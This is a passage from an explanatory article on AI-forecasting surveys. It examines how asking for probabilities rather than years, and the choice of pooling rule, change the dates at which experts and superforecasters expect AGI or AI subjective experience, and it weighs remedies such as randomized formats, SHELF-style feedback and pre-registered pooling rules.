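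But forecasters gave probabilities for one milestone, the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists, and dates for another, a system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar infers that the superforecasters saw the second milestone as easier to reach. Either this difference or the question format could explain the whole gap, and the data can't separate the two effects. Only 27 to 34 superforecasters answered each question, and as few as five AI experts did.

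A survey after the tournament came closer to holding the milestone constant. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years, which meant by the end of 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can hardly explain these gaps. The superforecasters' median probability of economic growth above 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. If they had all answered consistently, the median could not have been lower for the later year.

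### Recent surveys that randomize the format

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described the results as "coming soon". Adamczewski writes that the organization plans to use his code for future rounds. The code allows several pooling rules, so a new headline date could differ from 2047 partly because the rule has changed.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports another survey from 2024 that randomized the format, this time for questions about when AI systems with subjective experience will arrive. The respondents were 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the formats in the dates at which the curves reached 50% (p = 0.88).

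The raw answers differ more between the two formats. Researchers asked for years gave medians of 2030, 2050 and 2100 for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. Those asked for probabilities gave 25% by 2034, a little above what those dates imply, and only 70% by 2100. The gap was wider among the public, who gave a 90% chance by 2075 when asked for years but a 60% chance by 2100 when asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities produced flatter curves, as ESPAI also found for narrow tasks.

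Part of the difference probably arises because people asked for years couldn't answer "never". In answer to a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. Someone with that view can't name a year by which the probability reaches 90%. LEAP's two-part question avoids this problem, but it produces a conditional date that needs careful reporting.

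### Letting people see what their answers imply

ESPAI respondents type three numbers into text fields and never see the curve that the organizers fit to those numbers. Hana's fitted curve barely reflected her 90% date, and she would presumably have objected if she had seen it.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a protocol for obtaining probability distributions from experts, includes such a check. A facilitator fits a curve to an expert's judgments, tells her what it implies at points she wasn't asked about, and lets her revise. If the question were about a date, this would also bring in the other format, probabilities by given years. An expert who had named years for 10%, 50% and 90% would learn what probability her curve gives for the event happening by 2040, and could change her answers if it looked wrong.

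A survey could do much of this with software. LEAP already lets panelists drag their forecasts up and down a chart that includes past data. But people may accept whatever curve appears. Murphy and colleagues have tested how the chart's default settings affect answers, but their 2025 report does not include the results. Even with a perfect display, people would still anchor on their first answers, so those who start with years might still end up with earlier dates than those who start with probabilities.

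A more thorough version would ask everyone both sets of questions in random order, record the answers, and only then point out any conflict. Budescu and Du's accounting students forecast stock prices in both formats and were equally well calibrated in each. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (2024), Zhu, Petrov and colleagues had 1,147 people answer some of the same questions in both formats, in surveys held at different times. People's accuracy in the first and last surveys correlated at 0.58 when they gave values for fixed probabilities, but only at 0.26 when they gave probabilities. Asking for values was therefore better at identifying good forecasters, though some people gave values that fell as the probability rose, which suggests that they had misunderstood the format.

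Neither study had people reconcile their answers, so neither shows whether doing so would improve the forecasts. A reliable forecaster can also be wrong about the date, for example by being too early every time. Asking everything twice would also take a lot of time, since LEAP's experts already need most of an hour for five or six questions. And someone who has said both "50% in 20 years" and "30% within 20 years" may settle on 40% just to remove the contradiction, without thinking any further about AI.

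SHELF also has a group stage. After making private judgments, the experts discuss their reasons and agree on one distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing them. This agreement replaces the pooling rule, but reaching it takes a facilitator and a small group, so the method could not handle ESPAI's thousands of respondents. Discussion also doesn't reliably bring estimates closer together. During the 2022 tournament, the spread of superforecasters' median estimates fell by about 40% on both AI milestones, while the AI experts' spread rose by 35% on one and tripled on the other. There were so few AI experts that one or two people could have caused those increases. Still, the institute gave LEAP no team discussion, partly because debate in the tournament had generally failed to resolve disagreements.

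### Making the remaining choices visible

Randomizing the format and publishing both results is the only one of these remedies that directly measures the format effect, and ESPAI has shown that it works on a large scale. LEAP would have fewer than 170 experts in each format, which is probably enough to detect a doubling of the number of years until the forecast date, but not a difference of a few years. A panel that repeats its questions must also keep each person in the same format, or it will mistake the effect of switching formats for a change in opinion. Separate results still wouldn't show which format to believe, and journalists could quote whichever date they preferred.

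With almost no extra work, organizers could fix the pooling rule, the family of curves and the treatment of "never" before seeing any answers, so that nobody could choose them for the date they produce. This protection matters because the same ESPAI answers can give 20 years or 1,310. The chosen rule might still be a poor one, and a panel that later found a better rule would have to publish the dates from both for a while so that readers could follow the trend.

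Reporting two or more points, as Adamczewski advises, takes little more space than reporting one, but the points need labels. Murphy and colleagues caution against reading LEAP's median 25% and 75% values for work hours as an ordinary 50% interval, because the two values leave out most of the disagreement between experts. For the AGI question, a report could give "about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065" instead of "2050", which would include the chance that the panel never agrees.
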